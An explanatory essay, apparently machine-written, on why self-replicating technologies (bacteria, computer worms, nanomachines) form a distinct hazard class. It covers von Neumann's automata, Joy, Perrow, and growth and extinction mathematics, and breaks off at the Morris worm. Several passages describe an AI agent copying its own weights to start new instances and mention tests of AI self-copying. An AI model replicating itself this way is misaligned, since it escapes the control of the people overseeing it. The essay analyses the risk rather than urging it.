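# Runaway replication and runaway optimisation: why self-replicating technologies are treated as a separate class of hazard

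## What self-replication is and where the worry came from

Self-replicating technologies are artefacts that can make more of themselves. Some already exist, such as gene-edited bacteria, which divide like any other bacteria, and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human action. Others remain proposals, such as robotic factories the size of a living cell. Since the 1980s, some engineers and computer scientists have held that these technologies form a separate class of hazard, for which the precautions that suffice for ordinary machines, chemicals or weapons are not enough.

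Someone has to build every ordinary machine. If a factory ships ten thousand faulty heaters, at most ten thousand can catch fire, and the manufacturer can stop making more. A machine that copies itself can multiply without a factory. If one escapes, it may become two and then four, and the number a month later depends on the resources the copies find, even if their makers built only a few.

Self-replication, as used here, means that a system makes another system that can do the same. A yeast cell in bread dough buds off a second cell, which later buds off cells of its own. A horse and a donkey that produce a mule are not self-replicating in this sense, because mules are almost always sterile. Some papers, such as *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), reserve the term for exact copies. The looser sense is more useful for assessing hazards, because a mutated bacterium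 that can still divide multiplies as well as a faithful copy.

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether a machine, a program or an organism such as a rabbit. The doubling time is the time a population takes to double. If the bacteria in a carton of milk left in the sun go from one million to two million between noon and one o'clock, their doubling time is an hour. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Because every copy also makes copies, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, as long as the raw material lasted, compared with thirty-six if only the original made copies.

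### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself well before anyone could build one. He presented the scheme in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. Here, an automaton is a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules.

Von Neumann began with the puzzle of how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated than their ancestors. But a machine that builds another must presumably contain a full description of the product, plus the equipment to build from it, so the product should be simpler than its maker, and each generation of machines simpler than the last.

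Another difficulty arises if the machine carries a plan of itself. Its offspring will also need a plan to reproduce, so the plan must include a plan of the plan, which must include another, and so on without end.

To get round this, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Burks (1969), who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book, described the parts in more detail in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*. They include switches and delays for computing, girders for stiffness, a muscle-like element that moves things, a cutter, a welder, and a sensor that tells parts apart. The machine drifts among these and picks up what it needs. Its plan is also made of these parts, as a zig-zag chain of girders in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero.

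The machine has a constructor, which can build any machine from its description, and a copier, which can duplicate any description without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the copier to a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one. A controller runs the two in order.

1. Someone writes a description of the constructor, copier and controller, and inserts it into the machine. The description leaves itself out.
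2. The controller has the constructor read the description and build a second constructor, copier and controller from the floating parts. The new machine is complete except that it has no description, so it cannot yet reproduce.
3. The controller has the copier duplicate the description, symbol by symbol.
4. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and cuts it loose.

The new machine now has everything the old one had. The endless series of plans never starts because the machine uses one description in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. The description does not have to describe itself to be copied.

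Both halves of the arrangement are necessary. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) points out that a constructor supplied with its own description builds another constructor but does not pass the description on, so the offspring can do nothing further until someone supplies one from outside.

Von Neumann also noticed that the description can include an extra device, which is then built in every round of replication. An accidental change to the part describing this device passes harmlessly to the offspring, which make the altered device from then on. A change to the part describing the constructor, copier or controller usually stops the offspring from replicating. The scheme therefore allows inherited mutation, and so evolution.

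From all this von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes a later text in which he says that above the threshold the process "can become explosive". This is an early form of the idea that replicators are a separate class, although he was not writing about danger. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

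His result is one of logic and leaves most of the engineering problems unsolved. The only version he designed in detail runs on a grid of squares, each of which can take 29 states, and a single machine with its description fills roughly 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design does not account for fuel or energy and includes no means of repair.

### The same scheme in a bacterium and in a worm

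In a bacterium, the description is the DNA. The cell reads stretches of it as instructions for its ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. Before the cell divides, enzymes called DNA polymerases copy all of the DNA, regardless of its function. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the ribosomes to von Neumann's constructor, the polymerases to his copier, and the molecules that switch genes on and off to his controller.

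They add that the match is incomplete. A bacterium grows, duplicates its contents inside its own membrane and pinches in two, so the daughter starts with working machinery from the parent rather than being assembled in the open from loose parts. Von Neumann suspected that genes contain "general pointers" rather than a complete blueprint. Even so, he was right about the double use several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata* quotes the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, who later wrote that the lecture essentially explained how heredity works but had no effect at all on the people then studying it.

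A computer worm is a file used both as instructions and as data to be copied. The processor of an infected computer follows the instructions to search the network for a machine with a known security flaw and uses the flaw to get in. The worm then sends a copy of the same file to that machine and makes the machine run it, and the newly infected machine starts searching for others.

A computer worm largely lacks a constructor. It relies on finding a computer that people have already built, switched on and equipped with an operating system that will turn a file into a running program. This dependence also lets worms spread quickly, because the slow part of the construction is finished before the worm arrives.

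*The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) classes computer viruses as "trivial" replicators, along with crystals and biological viruses, because they rely on their surroundings to do what von Neumann's machine does from its own instructions. This distinction is sensible for studying how life began, but it is a poor guide to danger, since it classes the smallpox virus as trivial.

### Copying itself and being copied

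Many things exist in millions of copies without being replicators. The standard example is a sheet of paper in a photocopier. Zhang and colleagues note that copying the sheet requires a scanner and a copier, which are not part of it. The difference matters for safety because an object that relies on people to copy it stops multiplying when they stop.

Self-replication is harder to define than this example suggests, because every replicator needs some help, and a definition that required complete independence would exclude them all. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that humans cannot make all their own amino acids, that viruses depend on the cells they infect for nearly everything, and that no known organism builds itself from nothing.

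Doubrovinski defines self-replication by what happens when the object is altered. If the object has a part that does the copying, removing that part should stop the copying. A computer worm makes no more copies once its sending routine is disabled, whereas a photocopier copies a page just as readily after the page has been blanked out. In a true self-reproducer, the offspring also inherit changes to the parent's code but not damage to its machinery, because their own machinery is built anew from the code. Doubrovinski proves that this definition, framed for simple grid worlds like von Neumann's, excludes patterns that merely spread to neighbouring squares. The claim that it includes von Neumann's own machine still rests on unproved hypotheses. For practical purposes, it is often enough to apply a rougher test and ask whether the copying would continue if everyone involved walked away.

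Whether AI can replicate itself depends on what "AI" refers to. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes a trained AI model what it is, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A student who downloads a free chatbot to run on a laptop has downloaded its weights. Like the sheet of paper, such a file cannot copy itself on its own, and even if it is downloaded a million times, a person starts each download.

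An agent is an AI model set up to act by itself over many steps, for example a programming assistant that, when asked to fix a fault, opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Hintze explains that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) cannot normally read its own weights, but that an agent able to type commands on a computer could copy the file that holds them and start a second instance of itself. The weights are again used in two ways, since the computer runs them to produce the agent's behaviour and the agent copies them as an ordinary file. Like the worm, the agent relies on hardware that people have supplied.

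Hintze also built small language models that follow von Neumann's scheme almost literally. The description is a 1,791-byte text that serves as both the program that trains a new model and the data it is trained on. The new model learns to write out the same text, which starts the next round. Of twenty texts sampled in each of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 were perfect copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, much as von Neumann would have expected. Hintze then added a passage of comments, which the models copy but the computer never executes. When a word in that passage was garbled, all twenty of the altered model's offspring inherited the change, just as they would inherit a change to von Neumann's extra device.

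These models only reproduced, inside a sealed environment that ran each step for them, so the experiment is evidence about the logic of self-replication but provides little evidence about spread outside such an environment. By contrast, the agent that copies its weights file makes exact copies, so a line of such agents could multiply but would not evolve.

### From a puzzle in logic to a public worry

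Freitas and Merkle trace fears of self-replicating machines back to writers of the 1910s, but the modern discussion starts with von Neumann in the 1940s. In 1972 the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that such machines could end material scarcity but, if used carelessly, could open "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler's 1986 book applied the idea to molecular machines and introduced the grey goo scenario, in which such machines turn living matter into copies of themselves. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide public in April 2000. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) singled out robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines because they can self-replicate. Joy regarded replication on computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst take down a machine or a network. Since 2023 researchers have been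 testing whether AI models can copy themselves, which has renewed concern about replication on computer networks.

Writers often link runaway replication to runaway optimisation, the continued pursuit of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) past the point where further gains on it do harm, with nothing inside the system to stop it. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle retell in part, combines the two. Automatic factories keep up production after a war has ended, the survivors cannot signal to them that it is over, and the network keeps expanding and using up the planet's minerals.

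Outside fiction, runaway replication and runaway optimisation can easily occur separately. Mould spreads over a loaf without pursuing any target, and a hospital whose managers care only about waiting times can harm its patients without replicating itself. Evidence for one danger is therefore not evidence for the other, and each needs to be examined separately before the case of a system that does both.

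## How uncontrolled replication differs from an ordinary accident

An ordinary accident here means one whose harm is limited by the energy, material or devices present at the start. If a tank of chlorine bursts, the worst outcome depends on how much chlorine was in the tank. People who treat self-replicating technologies as a separate class of hazard believe that these technologies have no such limit. Joy's 2000 essay is the best-known statement of that view, though it conflates two separate ideas.

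### Joy's argument

Joy compared twentieth-century weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to mature in the twenty-first century. His essay is personal and loosely organised, but its main argument has four steps.

1. Engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots can make copies of themselves, or soon will.
2. A bomb does its damage once, whereas a single replicator can become many.
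3. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge is enough to use them.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause mass destruction, by accident or on purpose.

Joy's remedy was for researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

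Steps 1 and 2 form a premise about replication after a release, and step 3 is a premise about access, or who can cause a release. Either premise can be true without the other. A poison that anyone could make at home would let small groups commit mass killings, even though it would not replicate. Small groups could not make a virus that only a national laboratory could build, but the virus would still replicate.

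The worry about access predates Joy. In their reply to him, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recall the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light ordinary homes. Even Langer, an enthusiast, saw that there would be trouble if uranium reached "eccentrics and criminals".

Joy overstated how easily people could gain access to self-replicating technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shared his concern, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an example from biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The results soon appeared in the open scientific literature, which is good evidence that dangerous knowledge becomes public. But the researchers also had a laboratory and years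 of training, and anyone repeating their work would need much the same.

Replication makes access easier in one way. A group that wants a thousand tonnes of nerve gas has to manufacture all of it, while a group that wants a trillion bacteria only has to make the first few. But cheap weapons of any kind raise the problem of access, so the case for treating self-replicating technologies as a separate class of hazard has to rest on the premise about replication.

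### Three marks of the class

Joy's contrast between a bomb and a replicator is too rough to sort real cases. Three marks make it more exact:

- Multiplication: the harmful thing makes more harmful things.
- Found resources: it makes them from material and energy in its surroundings, and does not depend on a stock that someone has supplied.
- No human step: the copying goes on without anyone deciding to make the next copy.

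All three matter. Something that multiplies only within a supplied stock stops when the stock runs out, and if a person has to make each copy, the copying ends when people stop making them.

If a hazard has all three marks, the amount released no longer limits the harm. Ten grams of a poison can do about ten times the harm of one gram. But if bacteria that double every hour fall into a pond with enough nutrients for a trillion of them, the pond will end up with about a trillion whether ten fell in or ten thousand. Ten thousand would reach that number only about ten hours sooner. A very small release may die out by chance, but otherwise the nutrients set the limit.

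A partial recall also achieves less when the hazard can replicate. A manufacturer that retrieves 99 per cent of its faulty heaters has removed about 99 per cent of the danger. If someone kills 99 per cent of the bacteria while the pond is still rich in nutrients, the survivors make up the loss in less than seven hours. To end the problem, people must disable every copy or change the surroundings so that the remaining copies cannot replace themselves. Health workers ended smallpox in the second way, by vaccinating the people around each case until the virus could no longer spread.

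Biologists had raised the problem of recalling new organisms before Joy did. Discover's *then your eyes shall be opened and ye shall be as gods* quotes Robert Sinsheimer, an early critic of genetic engineering, who described new forms of life as "creations that we cannot undo".

### Hard cases

The table applies the marks to seven kinds of harm. Some of the verdicts are less obvious than they look.

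| Case | Multiplication | Found resources | No human step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | No | No | Nothing to copy | Ordinary accident |
| Defective part made by the million | No | No | No | Ordinary accident |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary accident |
| Forest fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the class |
| Invasive species | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the class |
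| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the class |
| Bank run | Yes | Yes | No | Outside the class, but not an ordinary accident |

A gas cloud from a chemical spill may drift across a whole city, but it thins out as it spreads, because the same amount of gas fills more air. A population of replicators can spread without thinning out, because the replicators make more copies of themselves along the way.

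A defective part may exist in a million copies with the same flaw, but a factory made each one. Like the faulty heaters and the photocopied page, the part does not copy itself.

The nuclear chain reaction is harder to classify because it does multiply. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, which split more nuclei, too quickly for anyone to intervene. But the reaction can run only in fuel that people have refined and packed together, and the explosion scatters that fuel. Joy was therefore right that a bomb goes off once, even though the reaction inside it multiplies.

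Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The reaction would then have found its fuel in the air, and the size of the bomb would hardly have limited the damage. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. According to Bostrom, we now know that igniting the atmosphere was physically impossible, which is the only reason the bomb does not count as a runaway hazard.

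A forest fire has all three features of uncontrolled replication: each burning tree can ignite others, the fuel is already there, and the fire spreads without anyone's help. A dropped match can start a fire that burns as much forest as one started by lightning, and if a crew leaves a few embers, the fire may start again.

For the purpose of control, a fire belongs with the replicators, even though it contains no description of itself. It also fails Doubrovinski's definition of self-replication, because if someone alters a flame, the flames it lights do not inherit the change. This lack of inheritance makes a fire easier to control than replicators that can evolve, since it cannot evolve a way across a firebreak. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, which Joy names as perhaps the biggest unintended consequence of a technology so far.

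Invasive species are the clearest example of uncontrolled replication. Brown and Duguid describe an Australasian seaweed, taxifolia, that escaped through the outlet pipes of aquariums and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California when they wrote. The conditions suited it, and it had no predators there. They say it does not threaten human life and is unlikely to, so a harm can belong to this class of hazard without being a catastrophe.

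The third mark has to concern only decisions to copy, because hardly any disease would qualify if other human actions counted against it. An epidemic has this mark even though people spread the virus by shaking hands and boarding aeroplanes, because none of them decides to make another copy of it. The "I love you" computer virus of 2000 has it too. It spread because people opened a message that appeared to come from an acquaintance, but they did not choose to copy the program.

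In a bank run, each depositor who withdraws money gives others a reason to withdraw theirs. The fear multiplies, and the withdrawals it causes come out of existing deposits. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) divides potential harms into those that stay local and those that propagate. A bank run would fall in the second group, with epidemics. The paper names pandemics, invasive species and financial crises together as products of a tightly connected world.

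Grouping bank runs with spreading seaweed helps show how far a harm might reach, but it obscures a difference in how to stop it. A bank run continues only if people keep deciding to withdraw their money, so it can end in a day if the government guarantees deposits and people believe the guarantee. An announcement cannot stop a seaweed from spreading. Bank runs therefore fall outside the class of self-replicating hazards, but they aren't ordinary accidents either, because the size of the first withdrawal does not limit the losses. A run in which computer programs moved the money without consulting anyone would come much closer to belonging in the class.

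### Perrow's normal accidents

Some ordinary accidents also seem to grow from almost nothing. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of how this happens. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow calls them normal because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if rare.

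Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* names two conditions for a normal accident. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that there is so little slack that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is usually plain.

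Three Mile Island had both. The accident there involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the core melted.

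Such a cascade can surprise everyone involved, but it runs through parts that somebody installed. Even if its containment had failed, the plant could have released only the radioactive material already inside. Normal accidents are therefore ordinary accidents in the sense used here. So are failures of a single component, which are far more common, and disasters caused by plain mismanagement, which is how Perrow classes Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal in India.

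Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and it led Perrow to ask why there had been only one such disaster when hundreds of chemical plants had the same potential. He answered that a catastrophe needs many things at once: a large volume of toxic or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, and people living nearby who have no warning. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but in each case some other condition was missing. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

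Luck in where a hazard lands protects people less well against a replicator than against an ordinary accident. The danger from a gas cloud passes if the cloud drifts over empty fields, but if even a few seeds of an invasive plant take root, the new plants can spread more seeds the following year.

Perrow's remedies also apply only partly to replicators. In his later book *The Next Catastrophe*, he recommended keeping smaller stocks of dangerous material with fewer people crowded around them, which American Scientist (2008) sums up in his phrase "shrink the targets". A smaller stock means a smaller explosion, but it does little to limit a replicator's spread. His other main recommendation was to build systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not bring down its neighbours. This also works against replicators, as firebreaks and quarantines show.

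Perrow's chart of risky systems puts work with DNA among the complex and tightly coupled ones, near chemical plants and aircraft. His theory can explain how a string of small failures might let an organism escape from a laboratory, but it explains little about what the organism does afterwards.

The same gap appears when people apply the theory to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on Perrow to distinguish linear from non-linear routes to disaster, and gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain that collapses after a minor disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies Perrow's ideas to organisations that use AI, but cautions that anyone doing so for a particular deployment must explain which interactions matter. Even an enormous supply chain collapse can be an ordinary accident, because it spreads between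 existing firms. An AI agent that copied itself onto new computers would add parts to the system as it spread.

### Whether replication makes a catastrophe

A catastrophe does not require replication. Bostrom's paper lists ways in which humanity might suddenly die out, ranked roughly by how probable he thought them in 2002. Nuclear war, which would be fought with warheads that already exist and cannot replicate, comes second, well above a genetically engineered virus. The ranking was tentative, but it shows that Bostrom, who took replicators very seriously, did not think they were always the greater danger.

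Joy thought that the world could eliminate the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons by getting rid of all but 100 of them. That is a sensible target for bombs, because 100 bombs can do only so much damage. A similar target wouldn't work for a contagious virus, because the virus replicates and 100 remaining infections could start the epidemic again.

Replication does not cause a catastrophe by itself. Bakers and cheesemakers work with self-replicating microbes every day. Most organisms stay where conditions suit them, and many of those that spread do little damage. The total harm depends on the number of copies and the harm each one does, and replication affects only the number.

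Taleb and colleagues come close to treating the ability to spread as decisive. They argue that cost-benefit analysis fails when an action could cause irreversible ruin, because no finite gain can make up for it. They also point out that small risks of ruin add up. If an action with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin is repeated ten thousand times, the total chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. They therefore call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but regard the harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.

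The arithmetic is right, but it applies to ruin, and their category of propagating harm is based on the assumption that harm that spreads is also ruinous. A modified crop that seeds itself in a neighbour's field has spread, but its ability to reproduce does not show that it could do irreversible damage to the whole planet.

Bostrom distinguishes hazards by whether they threaten human survival, not by whether they replicate. He argues that people cannot manage threats to human survival by trial and error, because they would not get a second try. He groups smallpox, influenza and AIDS with Bhopal and Chernobyl as disasters that people have learned to deal with from experience. On his account, some replicators are therefore familiar risks, and some hazards that do not replicate are unprecedented.

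Self-replicating technologies can reasonably be treated as a separate class because they pose a different kind of control problem, whether or not the harm is larger. The manager of a chlorine plant can keep less chlorine on site, accept that small leaks will happen and clean up most of each one. With a replicator, even a small leak can grow, and a clean-up that removes 99 per cent of the copies may have to begin again. More of the effort has to go into preventing releases and detecting them early, while there are still few copies to find.

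Designers can also remove one of the features that set uncontrolled replication apart from an ordinary accident. For nanomachines, Bostrom suggested avoiding self-replication altogether, or making the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature, so that their surroundings could not sustain them. Because these precautions exist, he considered an accident with nanomachines a smaller concern than deliberate misuse.

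### Brown and Duguid's reply

Brown and Duguid agreed with Joy that self-replication was a real danger, but they objected to his claim that society was hurtling forward with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They argued that technology and society shape each other as they develop, and that people who extrapolate from the technology alone leave out most of what will slow it down.

Brown and Duguid's main historical example is Thomas Malthus, who worried about the self-replication of human beings. Malthus argued that population grows by multiplication and food only by addition. By their account, he calculated that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people and only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Farming became far more productive, and people who moved to cities had smaller families. Brown and Duguid add that the mistake did harm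 by providing a justification for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

Brown and Duguid then make two points about replicators. The first is that a replicator depends on its surroundings and can fail by being too successful. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently, for example, destroys what it needs to reproduce. They add that artificial replicators would be especially dependent on their surroundings, and quote the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who wrote that such systems work in "carefully controlled artificial environments".

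People can also organise against a replicator, unlike the native seaweeds that taxifolia displaces. They have changed their surroundings to stop disease by washing their hands, no longer spitting in public, passing sanitary codes and tracking infections. Computer users can disconnect from a network, and they can also use the same network that spreads a virus to distribute the fix.

This reply challenges the premise about replication. Brown and Duguid do not deny the first mark, that such things could multiply, but they question the assumption that the resources a replicator needs will stay available while people watch and do nothing. Their reply is weaker against the premise about access. They point out that laboratories monitor one another, which may well deter a careless researcher, but Joy was also worried about people who work alone and in secret.

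Brown and Duguid doubted that robots could become a threat, partly because they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That part of their reply is out of date, since machines now converse fluently and write working software. The argument from dependence on surroundings has held up better because it does not rely on machines lacking intelligence.

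Brown and Duguid argue that society pushes back against harmful technologies, but it can do so too late. Sanitary reform took decades, and many people died of cholera and typhoid in the meantime. One of their own examples is StarLink, a genetically engineered maize whose developer earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions because it had contaminated other crops. Society did push back, but only after the maize had spread. People can restrain a replicator only if they act faster than the copies accumulate, and they have much less time to do so if the copies double every hour than if they double every year.

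## Why the harm can grow exponentially, and what stops it

Suppose N0 copies of a replicator escape and the population doubles every T hours. After one doubling time there are 2 × N0 copies, after two there are 4 × N0, and after k there are 2^k × N0. A period of t hours contains t/T doubling times, so the number of copies at time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

This is exponential growth, in which the population multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The formula holds only while nothing runs out and nobody interferes, so it describes the early part of an outbreak but not the later part.

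If half as many copies escape, the formula gives (N0/2) × 2^(t/T) = N0 × 2^((t − T)/T), which is the original curve shifted T hours later. Halving a release of replicators therefore delays the harm by one doubling time, whereas a chlorine spill half the size does roughly half the harm permanently. The delay is still useful if a countermeasure is coming. If a vaccine will arrive on a fixed date, for example, halving the release halves the number of cases on that date.

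The same formula gives the number of copies that responders face if they arrive late. If the copies double every six hours, responders who arrive after 24 hours face 2^4, or 16, times the starting number. If the copies double every hour, those responders face 2^24, or about 17 million, times the starting number. Copying six times faster makes the population about a million times larger because the doubling time is in the exponent. The response time is also in the exponent, so arriving sooner helps. Responders who arrive after 12 hours face 4 times the starting number in the slow case and 4,096 times in the fast one.

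### The threshold at one

A population's reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it stops or someone removes it. After n generations, N0 copies have become about N0 × R^n, so the population grows exponentially if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. At an R of 1.1, growth is still exponential, but doubling takes more than seven generations.

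Defenders can therefore win without destroying every copy at once. Suppose they remove a fraction f of each generation before it can reproduce. Each copy then leaves R × (1 − f) successors on average, and this falls below 1 only if

f > 1 − 1/R

The share of each generation that must be removed to make the population shrink depends on R, the average number of new replicators each one produces. If R is 1.25, removing slightly more than 20 per cent is enough. If R is 2, the share must be more than half, and if R is 10, it must be more than 90 per cent.

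Removal has to continue, because the survivors of a single purge replace what was lost. Even after a purge of 99.9 per cent, the population recovers in about ten doublings. Removing only 60 per cent works better if it is done in every generation. If R is 2, the population then shrinks by a fifth each generation, and a million copies fall to about one in 62 generations.

Below the threshold, the release of a replicator is much like an ordinary accident. One copy leaves R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) including the first copy. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives this as the average size of an outbreak that cannot sustain itself. An infection with an R of 0.1 causes about 1.1 cases for each one introduced, and one with an R of 0.9 causes ten. The total is proportional to the number introduced, so halving the release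 halves the harm. Near the threshold, however, small changes in R have large effects, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average outbreak ten times larger.

A population of copies grows when R is above 1, and the doubling time measures how fast. If each active copy makes K new copies an hour and stays active for L hours on average, then R = K × L. While nobody is removing copies, the population doubles about every 0.69/K hours. To bring R below 1, defenders must therefore cut the average active life of a copy to less than 1/K hours, or about 1.44 of those doubling times.

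### Why a lone copy often dies out

Because R is an average, a replicator with an R well above 1 can still die out by chance while there are few copies. Mathematicians study this with a branching process, a model in which each copy makes a random number of further copies, independently of the others and with the same probabilities.

Let u be the probability that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, explain how to find it. With probability p0 the first copy makes no others, and the line is finished. With probability p1 it makes one, whose own line must then die out, which has probability u. With probability p2 it makes two, and both lines must die out, which has probability u². Adding up the cases gives

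u = p0 + p1·u + p2·u² + p3·u³ + …

The answer depends on how the number of offspring varies. A common assumption is the Poisson distribution, which arises when a copy has very many independent chances to reproduce and each is unlikely to succeed, as when a worm tries thousands of random addresses. The sum then simplifies to u = e^(R(u − 1)).

When R is 2, we can solve the equation by repeated substitution. Putting u = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.135, the chance that the first copy makes no others. Putting in 0.135 gives 0.177, the chance that the line is extinct within two generations. The next values are 0.193 and 0.199, and the series settles at 0.203. About 20 per cent of lone copies therefore leave no lasting line, even though the average copy makes two more. In two-thirds of these failures, the first copy makes no others.

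The value u = 1 always solves the equation. According to *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution, and extinction is certain if R is 1 or less.

Uneven reproduction makes early extinction much more likely. If one copy in ten makes twenty others and the remaining nine make none, R is still 2, but the equation gives a 92 per cent chance that a lone copy's line dies out. The 20 per cent figure therefore holds for the Poisson case but not in general. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses a simpler formula, 1/R, which assumes more variation than the Poisson distribution and gives 50 per cent for an R of 2.

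This protection disappears quickly as the number of copies rises. In the Poisson case, the chance that two separate lines both die out is about 4 per cent, and for ten lines it is about one in eight million. Because a line can die out by chance, a single release that dies out is weak evidence that R is below 1, and the next one may take hold.

Boudreau and colleagues point out that the model assumes an infinite population that does not react to the epidemic, and a pathogen that does not mutate. The model can estimate the chance that an outbreak gets going, but not where it will stop.

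### What slows the growth

Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for continuous exponential growth. The replicators need abundant material, energy and information. They must be able to dispose of waste without interfering with replication. They must have room to position themselves and move. They must also be free of excessive mortality, predators and other restrictions. If any of these conditions fails, growth may slow or stop.

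The simplest brake is a shortage of new places to spread. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the standard equation for a worm that picks its targets at random. Let a be the fraction of vulnerable computers already infected, and K the number of new victims that one infected computer finds per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on computers that already have it, and only the fraction 1 − a of its potential victims remains. The infected fraction therefore grows at the rate

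da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation. Its solution is a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − m))), where m is the moment at which half the vulnerable computers are infected. While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. At the halfway point each infected computer finds new victims at half the original rate, and the curve then flattens, completing an S shape. The infected share takes about 6.6 of the original doubling times to climb from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the same time again to reach 99 per cent. Observers who see only the first few per cent cannot easily tell from the curve where it will level off.

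Saturation limits the harm only if growth stops at a low level. A worm that stops spreading because it has infected every vulnerable computer has not been usefully contained.

Geometry can slow replicators long before they run out of material. Freitas and Merkle describe identical self-replicating factories packed side by side on a plain. Factories in the middle soon have no room for another copy. If the factories are hexagonal, doubling stops after five generations, and only those at the edge can keep reproducing. If the edge then advances at a steady speed, the colony's area grows with the square of its age. At ten days old, the colony takes about four days to double; at a hundred days old, it takes about 41. In three dimensions, the population can grow at most with the cube of time, because replicators can spread outward only at a limited speed.

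If some copies can travel far, they can delay or prevent this slowdown. Freitas and Merkle note that starting colonies at many well-separated places postpones the change to slower growth, and seeds carried by the wind have much the same effect. The growth of a worm that picks random internet addresses is not confined to an outer edge, because each infected computer can reach a victim on another continent as easily as one next door.

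Deaths slow growth too, since a population grows at its birth rate minus its death rate. Predators cause deaths but seldom wipe out their prey, because a predator that eats most of its prey starts to starve. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles, as those of the Canadian lynx and the snowshoe hare do. Human defenders do not starve when the copies become scarce, so they can continue until none are left. But they have to organise first, and three computer worms show how much that delay can matter.

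### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in security without drawing attention to the program, so he tried to limit the number of copies. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and if so, it normally did not add another.

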